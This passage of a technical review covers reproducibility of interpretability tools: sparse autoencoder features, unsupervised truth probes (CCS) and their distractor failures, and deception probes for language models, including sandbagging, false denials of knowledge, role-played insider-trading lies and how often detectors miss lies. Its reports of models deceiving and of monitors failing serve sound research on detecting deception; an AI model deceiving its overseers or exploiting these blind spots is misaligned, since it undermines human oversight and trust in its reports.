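Researchers who want features they can name once and reuse can combine several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They then trained the resulting SAE for about two million more tokens. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. On a standard set of tests, its features were slightly easier to explain (0.85 against 0.82) and slightly better for detecting concepts (0.67 against 0.66), but slightly worse on two other measures. An SAE built from the features with the lowest reappearance rates did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

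Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. The method requires training several SAEs first, and they do not claim that a single run could become as stable without losing reconstruction accuracy.

### Whether the network uses its stable features

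SAE training can reliably find a direction that GPT-2 does not use. The masking experiment provides some evidence that GPT-2 uses the stable features, since its predictions got worse when they were removed. But the experiment removed random groups of features, and some features in those groups may have had no effect. The worse predictions also do not show that GPT-2 treats each feature as a separate unit, because a feature that combines two simpler ones would also carry information that the network needs.

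In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested individual features in a small artificial network whose true features were known. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), 22 true features each matched an SAE feature with a similarity of at least 0.9. For two of them, that SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present, so removing the SAE feature had no effect. The same happened for 17 of 22 in a poorly trained SAE, and for one of seven matched concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2.

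One cause is that a network can store two features in exactly opposite directions. Bal counted opposite directions as a match, so one SAE feature could match both stored features even though it could fire for only one. The reappearance rate does not count opposite directions as a match. Bal compared SAE features with known concepts rather than with features from other seeds, so these numbers do not measure how many stable features have no effect.

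## Fifty unsupervised truth probes on the same activations

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after training it, but they choose a linear probe's concept beforehand. They usually train the probe on labelled examples, which aren't available for statements whose truth nobody knows. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They hoped that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way.

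### How the probe learns without labels

The researchers turn each yes/no question $q$ into a contrast pair, such as $x^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the language model and record the activations, which differ because the final words differ and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, they normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No".

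The probe turns each normalised activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero.

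Suppose the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. If the probe assigned 0.5 to both, the total loss would be 0.25.

A probe that gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05, although it gets the answer wrong. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires the correct answers. They also describe a way to identify the false group without the correct answers. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are fish" fall into different groups, the statement that cats are both must be false, so the group containing that statement is the false one.

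Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. Across five language models and ten datasets, the CCS probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

### Any yes/no property can reach the lowest loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Let $h(q)$ be any property that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its two losses are

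$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0,$$
$$\min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The total is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. It uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, $\min\{p(x^+), p(x^-), 1-p(x^+), 1-p(x^-)\}^2$. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 then have a total loss of 0.02. Replacing each probability with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. Reversing the answers to a chosen set of questions in this way can turn any probe into one that tracks any other property with the same loss.

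The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can detect only properties that the activations encode along a direction, and they may not encode the number of letters this way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that which probe training finds then depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model, and that there is no good reason to expect these to make a truth probe more likely.

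### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes with 50 seeds in each of several settings and reported all of them. The seeds changed only the probe's starting weights. Their main language model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they used two methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. K-means sorts these differences into two clusters.

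The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all these methods did well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many CCS seeds produced probes that identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while the rest produced probes that identified neither the word nor the sentiment reliably.

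In the next experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, who was right about the review only half the time. The CCS probes no longer split across seeds. They predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review itself, as did PCA and k-means.

In the third experiment, the prompt only implied an opinion. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and half the texts were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice avoiding the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the correct one. Nearly all the CCS probes did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were accurate on both kinds of text.

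### How a random word comes to look like truth

"Banana" can affect a CCS probe even though the word appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a language model may represent a combination of properties, such as "positive" together with "Banana", along a separate direction.

Suppose one number in the activation is 2.5 for "positive" and −2.5 for "negative" when the prompt ends in "Banana", but 1.5 and −1.5 when it ends in "Shed". The average is 2 for "positive" and −2 for "negative". Normalisation subtracts these averages, so the banana pairs become 0.5 and −0.5, while the shed pairs become −0.5 and 0.5. Every pair still has opposite values, as the consistency loss requires, but the order of the signs now depends only on the added word.

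The CCS loss also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a probe can give confident answers more easily there. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B, with 30 seeds. On Amazon reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss averaged 94% accuracy, about the same as full CCS, while those trained with only the consistency loss averaged 67%. The consistency loss, which is meant to capture the logic of truth, therefore contributed little here. This helps explain why PCA, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, gives similar results to CCS. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PCA averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

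### Seeds that agree on the wrong property

The loss did not favor truth in any of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but comparing seeds revealed this in only some of them. When Alice's opinion was implied, the probes split, which showed that the loss allowed at least two answers. When her opinion was explicit, the probes agreed with one another, so a researcher who took agreement as a sign of success would have mistakenly trusted them.

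This is probably because different starting weights lead to different properties only when more than one is prominent in the activations. The clearest example is the topic task with "Banana" and "Shed" added. The correct topic lay along the direction of greatest variation and the added word along the direction of second-greatest variation, and some CCS seeds found the topic while others found the word. Prominence explains less of the results on the film reviews, where many seeds missed the added word even though it stood out far more than the sentiment.

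If seeds split evenly between two properties, five seeds would all land on the same one, hiding the split, only about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$). When Alice's opinion was explicit, even thousands of seeds might not have revealed the problem. Averaging the probes would not have helped either, as with the reward models that all favoured longer summaries.

The probes disagree because the CCS loss does not determine which property a probe learns. Whether a review is positive has a definite answer, and a larger test set would not remove the disagreement, since a probe that identifies bananas perfectly would still do so. Choosing the seed with the lowest loss does not solve the problem, because the loss may be just as low for the wrong property. Developers of supervised probes can choose between seeds by testing them on labelled examples, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*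 (2026) did with 100 seeds per probe, but CCS is meant for cases where there are no labels.

### Replies from defenders

The theorems do not invalidate CCS's experimental successes. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others with different tasks and answer words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, so they had probably not just learned a quirk of those reviews. When the researchers put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one language model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall. These results suggest that truth, or something close to it, is often prominent in the activations, but they do not show that a researcher could tell when it isn't.

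Another reply is that the experiments with Alice are artificial. Their results do vary between language models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, was less affected. Alice's explicit opinion had a clear effect on it only after being repeated several times, and even then the seeds tended to split. Her implied opinion had no clear effect on accuracy. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on other models, with 50 probes in each, and also found weaker effects. On Mistral 7B, most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on the reviews when the prompt included Alice's explicit opinion, but only a few tracked that opinion. The split over her implied opinion did not reappear on any of three models.

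They also proposed a repair, called cluster normalisation. It first groups similar pairs, then subtracts averages within each group. In the numerical example, the banana pairs and the shed pairs would each have their own average, so that number would become zero in every text. The repair helped CCS considerably on Mistral 7B, though it remained less accurate than a probe trained with labels:

| Added to the prompt | CCS | CCS with repair | PCA | PCA with repair | Trained with labels |
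|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's explicit opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has also suggested that only a few features in a language model will behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Extra logical tests could shorten the list. For example, there is no reason to expect a probe that detects "Banana" to handle "A and B" correctly. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict internet text, and those beliefs would pass many of the same logical tests as the model's own knowledge.

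### Removing the random start

Schouten and Bloem showed in 2025 that the random start is not essential to CCS. Their version calculates a solution directly. It gives each direction $v$ the score

$$-2\sum_i (v \cdot x_i^+)(v \cdot x_i^-),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ now stand for the normalised activations of pair $i$. A product is negative when the two activations fall on opposite sides of zero, so the score is high for directions that separate many pairs widely. A standard calculation ranks a full set of directions at right angles to one another, and the top one serves as the probe. The result is the same every time. The table compares its accuracy with that of 30 CCS seeds on Llama 2 7B:

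| Dataset | Worst CCS seed | Median CCS seed | Best CCS seed | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |

On the Amazon dataset, one direction scored far above the rest, and all the seeds did equally well. The scores were more even on datasets where the seeds varied, which is consistent with several properties competing. A researcher could therefore use the scores as a warning of this problem without needing labels.

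The direct method removes the disagreement between seeds, but its top direction on COPA captures the wrong property. COPA questions ask for the more plausible cause or effect, for example whether a host's dinner guests "went hungry" or "were gracious". In the examples that Schouten and Bloem inspected, the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS seed, but identifying it as the better direction required labels.

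More recent methods still have trouble with prominent properties other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt included a professor's answer that matched one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and cluster normalisation did not help appreciably. In another, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

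The exceptions were ensembles of up to 256 PCA directions. Unlike probes from different seeds, these directions differ by design, so an ensemble can capture a property that a single probe would miss. Even so, no method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to check against.

### Whose knowledge the probe should find

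The wording of the prompt can matter even without an inserted distraction. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". In a similar test by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral 7B, average CCS accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with the instructions and 76% with the professor prompt. Probes trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was equally available in each case.

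A researcher without labels has no principled way to choose between these prompts. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody yet has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a language model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. Whether a film review is positive is a definite question, but "what the model knows" could mean its default answer, the answer it gives as a careful professor, or the best answer that any prompt can draw out. The concept is ill-posed to that extent, and adding constraints to the loss cannot settle which meaning to use.

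## Deception probes, and what changes them when the seed does not

Researchers normally build a deception probe by fitting a logistic regression to activations from responses they have labelled honest or deceptive. The standard training objective for such a probe has exactly one best solution, so the random starting point usually doesn't affect the result, whereas CCS probes, which are trained without labels, differed depending on where they started.

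### Why new seeds return the same probe

Give each training response a label $y_i$, which is 1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. The probe scores the activation $x_i$ as $w \cdot x_i + b$, and training minimises

$$L(w, b) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\big) + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The sum is large when many scores have the wrong sign. The second term, the regularisation penalty, discourages long weight vectors.

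Suppose two probes with different weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both reached the lowest possible loss, and consider the probe halfway between them. The sum is convex, so at the halfway point it is no higher than the average of its values for the two probes. The penalty is strictly below its average, because

$$\Big\|\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{\|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2}{2} - \frac{\|w_1 - w_2\|^2}{4}.$$

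The halfway probe would therefore have a lower loss than either of the two supposedly best ones, which is impossible. The cut-off $b$ is also unique as long as both labels occur. The solver reaches the same probe from any starting point, apart from a small error that depends on when it stops.

Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that the probe has found deception. If a researcher shuffled the labels, training would still produce the same meaningless probe with every seed.

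Probes can also agree when many different solutions fit the training data equally well. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,984 independent directions are orthogonal to every example, and adding any of them to $w$ leaves all the training scores unchanged. The penalty rules them out only because they make $w$ longer, so the data alone do not determine the direction. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions this surplus of directions in discussing why deception probes fail on new kinds of lie.

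### Probes without a penalty, and probes with hidden layers

If $\lambda$ is zero and some probe separates the two classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum. Doubling that probe's $w$ and $b$ always lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that as the penalty shrinks, the probe tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A short training run without a penalty can stop well before reaching that direction. Plain gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training examples, so the random starting values would never change in the other 1,984 directions.

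In practice, changing the seed often has a modest effect on accuracy. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained probes without a penalty on 48 sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the probe had to identify who would leave. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the best probe's accuracy was at most 0.064, or about three sentences. The largest deviation was for a language model on which the probes averaged only 57%.

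A probe's direction can be more sensitive to the random seed than its accuracy is. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concepts, such as care and fairness, and tracked the average cosine similarity between their directions as the language model trained. In a first version without a fixed seed, the average jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at regular intervals. Fixing the seed removed the jumps, but a different fixed seed might give different values.

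A probe with a hidden layer has a non-convex loss, so different seeds can lead to different solutions. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained such probes to predict whether answers by Llama 3.1 8B were correct. These are uncertainty probes rather than deception probes, but they use the same kind of activations. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five seeds on SciQ, a set of science questions. The best possible score is 1, and chance is 0.

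| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Other datasets, including some with the same task | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Datasets with a different task | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

As with the image classifiers, the seed matters more out of distribution. One final-layer probe trained on a different task scored −0.33, although its five seeds averaged close to zero. When Stacey and colleagues averaged the middle-layer scores over three test datasets, the standard deviations fell to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, roughly as expected if a seed's score on one dataset were unrelated to its scores on the others. The averages are steady enough for comparing methods.

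### New training examples

To get a different regularised linear probe, a researcher has to change something other than the seed. The mildest change is to draw new training examples from the same source.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this for vectors that represent a concept such as "striped". To compute one, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate activations for striped images from those for randomly chosen images. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and varied the $N$ random ones. Under mild assumptions, including that the vector approaches a limit as $N$ grows, they proved that its variance falls roughly as $1/N$. Their experiments with images, text and tables were consistent with this. Averaging $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$, so ten runs with 100 random examples each should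 give about as stable a vector as one run with 1,000.

This variation is noise, since more samples remove it. But a number calculated from the vector may not stabilize at the same rate. Researchers often report the share of zebra images for which moving the activation along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". If moving along the limiting vector would leave the score unchanged for some images, a tiny error in the estimated vector can make their scores rise or fall, and the share can keep varying however large $N$ becomes.

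The limit also depends on the concept examples, and one widely used image collection has only about 50 for a typical concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when computed from different datasets. Adding random examples would make each of those vectors more stable without bringing them closer together.

Reblitz-Richardson varied the concept examples. Each moral concept had 32 training pairs, each pairing a moral sentence with a matched neutral one, and the activations had 2,048 dimensions. He bootstrapped the probe 200 times, each time drawing 32 pairs with replacement from the original 32 and retraining it. The average cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and mostly above 0.80 in the other ten. Accuracy was perfect or nearly so at almost every layer, so it did not reveal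 that the early directions were less certain.

A similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. If the resampled probes differ from the original about as much as the original differs from an ideal probe trained on unlimited data, two probes trained on separate sets of 32 pairs would have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is well above the average similarity of about 0.26 between different moral concepts. The probes can therefore distinguish care from fairness, but the exact angles between concepts are less reliable.

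### A different estimator

A researcher can also keep the examples and change the formula that turns them into a direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as one from a developer to answer in a data format and one from a user to answer in prose. They tried to predict from the model's activations which instruction it would follow.

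They used three estimators. The first, the mean difference, is the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other. The second adjusts this difference for how much activations vary within each class, and the third is logistic regression. Their best accuracies were 81%, 97% and 92%, but they found very different directions. Across layers, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.02 between the mean difference and its adjusted version, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the adjusted version and logistic regression. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.01.

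Probes with very different directions can make identical predictions. Suppose two numbers in the activations are both 1 for every deceptive response and both −1 for every honest one. A probe that uses only the first number and one that uses only the second agree on every response, although their directions are at right angles. They would disagree on a response where the first number is 1 and the second is −1, but the data contains none.

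The estimators can also differ because they solve different problems. In Sadeghi and Becker's notation, the mean difference is $\Delta\mu$ and the adjusted version is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by 8 in one number and by 3 in another, so the mean difference is (8, 3). Suppose also that the two numbers vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 5 and 1. Dividing by the variances, 25 and 1, gives (0.32, 3), which relies almost entirely on the less variable number. The two directions are 63 degrees apart. With normally distributed activations, the mean difference classifies 82% of examples correctly and the adjusted version 96%.

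Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results need a similar qualification, because their three probes differed in quality. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt phrased them reached 80%. The mean-difference probe reached 81%, so it may have captured little beyond this information, but the other two probes clearly captured more.

The best direction also depends on what it is used for. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing a model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the most effective directions for changing behaviour were at least as close to the mean difference as the best directions for detection. So even with one dataset and one definition, several directions could reasonably be called the model's "truthfulness direction".

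### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Changing the subject matter of the training data may reveal as little as changing the seed. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the prompts for all three subjects followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognise instead of deception.

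*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varies the definition of deception as well as the subject. It builds on a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The model, Gemma 2 9B, receives a system prompt telling it to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a factual statement such as "The blue whale is the...". The statement is the same in both cases and stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe can learn only the effect of the prompt.

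Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, sets of facts, layers and ways of selecting words. The choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt's share was 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. However, these shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the prompts described very different behaviors while the facts were all short statements.

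For the main experiment, they wrote prompts for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten existing datasets and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one (chance is 0.5). The probe built from the original, general prompt averaged 0.689. The single probe that did best across all datasets, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

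The last figure is too favourable, because choosing the best probe by its score on the test data favours lucky probes. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, much as Jordan did with his image classifiers. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% for random picks, and the rank correlation between the halves averaged 0.69. Chance in the choice of test items therefore doesn't explain most of the ranking. But a probe that exploits a quirk of one dataset would do best on both halves, so this test cannot show that the best probe suits a type of deception.

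A second test used artificial data for each of the 16 types. The matched probe ranked among the top three of the 16 probes for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance. It beat the general probe for 12 types. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes did well too. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated, at 0.85 on average. The 16 prompts therefore seem to produce only a handful of distinct detectors.

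### Several concepts or narrow training sets

These results could mean either that the model represents different types of deception in different ways or that each probe learned something specific to its narrow training set.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide some evidence for narrow training in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's responses in deceptive role-play and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They then limited the probe to between 8 and 15 of the main directions of variation in the role-play data. Still trained only on role-play, the probe reached about 0.93 on the trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to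 probes trained on those datasets directly.

The role-play data therefore contained signals that transfer, which the ordinary probe had mixed with others that do not. However, the researchers used labelled examples from each test dataset to choose the directions, and they selected only five directions for more than one dataset. This is weaker evidence for a shared concept than a single set of directions that worked on every dataset would be. When a language model chose one set of 19 directions without seeing the test data, the score on trading reports rose to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging reached only 0.662.

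Al Zami and colleagues found a case that favours the other explanation. They used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies produced by language models. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they can answer. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. A similar probe on the model's middle layer usually scored the lies higher, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

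To test what such detectors respond to, Al Zami and colleagues selected replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. A direction that separated deceptive from honest role-play was no better at telling these lies from the honest replies than random directions typically are. They then built a different direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Detecting these lies seems to require information about what the model knows, which a contrast between honest and deceptive characters may not capture.

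Broader training data might still help with other lies. With the false denials excluded, a probe trained on all the other Llama datasets together scored roughly 0.92, about the same as Al Zami and colleagues' best role-play direction. But they also cite a 2026 study in which a probe trained on several settings together did no better than the best probe trained on a single setting.

A more decisive experiment would train one linear probe on many types of deception, with honest examples matched in wording, topic and role, and compare it with a dedicated probe for each type. If the joint probe did about as well on every type, including types left out of its training, narrow training sets would be the better explanation. If it did clearly worse than the dedicated probes even with plenty of data on every type, no single direction would be enough to detect them all. Researchers would need to retrain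 both kinds of probe on resampled examples, because changing only the seed would reproduce the same probes.

Deception could be a well-defined concept even if the joint probe failed. "Vehicle" has a reasonably clear meaning, although a network may represent boats and bicycles differently. Whether "deception" has a clear enough meaning depends on how people label the examples.

### What counts as deception by a model

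Published definitions differ on whether deception requires beliefs or goals. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) requires that the falsehood help the model follow its instructions. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) considers only misleading behavior and makes no assumption about beliefs.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses an imagined system to show how far these approaches can diverge. The system flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit doing so. A purely behavioral definition would count those cases as deceptive, although nothing in the system selects a false report because it misleads anyone.

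Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A misleading response may instead be a learned reflex, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has got it let into the garden before. It may also be role-play. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent hiding a security breach from the president, the model assured him that all was well, but it described its own posture and steady voice as a novelist would. The benchmark that supplied the prompt would label this response dishonest.

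A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the claim may therefore be sincere. In another test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer to someone who claimed to be building a biological weapon, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model intent on deceiving the user would probably not have done.

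Experiments could help settle some of these doubts. For example, if a model stops giving a false answer when the listener already knows the truth, this suggests that it gave the answer partly to mislead the listener. But whether role-play should count as deception is a matter of definition, which no experiment on the model can settle. This question affects the insider-trading data that Yoo and Skapars used, because the prompt casts the model as a trader under pressure. Shkolnikov questions whether lies told in that role show an intention of the model's own, as do Smith and colleagues.

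Researchers could test how much an unsettled definition of deception matters by labelling the same transcripts under two definitions, training a probe on each set of labels, and counting the responses on which the probes disagree. Comparing seeds would not expose this problem. Disagreement among human labellers who apply the same instructions is a different problem, though both can leave a classifier without a single correct target.

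### Whether a probe needs one concept

A probe can be useful without capturing deception in general. A company that wants to catch false denials of knowledge, for example, doesn't need to decide whether role-play is lying. Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which behaviors worry them most, such as concealing capabilities, and to build and test probes for those. Smith and colleagues also see value in detecting specific, well-defined behaviors in current models, even if these are not strategic deception.

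The probe still has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one response in a thousand were a lie, a detector that caught 47% of lies would flag about 47 lies and 1,000 honest answers in every 100,000 responses. That could be accurate enough for choosing which responses to examine, but not for accusing a model of lying.

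Smith and colleagues' objection still applies to the use that concerns them most, detecting a capable model that deliberately deceives its developers. A probe may work on such a model, but without confidently labelled examples nobody can measure how often it would miss the deception.

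## Toxicity classifiers and preference models when annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot answers is better. Toxicity classifiers trained with different seeds often give the same label to comments that people dispute, and they often differ on comments that people agree about. A developer therefore can't reliably find the contested comments by retraining a classifier instead of paying several people to read each comment.

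### Equally accurate classifiers with different labels

Predictive multiplicity means that several classifiers are equally accurate overall but give some items different labels. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured it in two ways. Arbitrariness is the share of items on which at least two classifiers conflict. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of classifiers that conflict on an item, averaged over all items. In this invented example, three people and five classifiers label six posts as toxic (T) or not toxic (N):

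| Post | Three people | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 | Classifier 5 | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T T T | T | T | T | T | T | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | T T N | T | T | T | T | T | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | T T T | N | T | T | T | T | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | N N T | N | T | T | N | T | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | N N N | N | N | N | T | N | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | N N N | N | N | N | N | N | 0 of 10 |

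Every classifier matches the annotators' majority label on five of the six posts. The classifiers give conflicting labels to three posts, so arbitrariness is 50%, while pairwise disagreement is 14/60, or 23%. The annotators agree on posts 3 and 5, where the classifiers conflict, but split on post 2, where the classifiers agree.

Arbitrariness, measured as the share of posts on which any runs conflict, rises as researchers train more classifiers. If 5% of runs would call a post toxic, five runs have a 23% chance of conflicting over it, and 35 runs have an 83% chance. The chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree stays at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% however many are trained. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) double this pairwise disagreement so that an even split scores 1. They prove that the number of runs needed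 to estimate it grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so a moderate number of runs can cover a large dataset.

Their experiments also show that conflicts can come entirely from the training method. They trained logistic regressions, which normally have a single best solution, but added random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Models with the same level of privacy and similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions, and stronger privacy increased the conflict. The examples and their labels were the same throughout, so the conflicts don't show whether the labels were contested.

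### Forty toxicity classifiers

Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned the language model ToxDectRoBERTa 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxicity. They also fine-tuned a related model, RoBERTa, 20 times on the Jigsaw dataset. Each run's seed set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They dropped runs that did worse than a public model of the same kind, which left 35 ToxiGen runs and 16 Jigsaw runs. The table shows how the runs did on four datasets, along with the accuracy of the public ToxiGen model.

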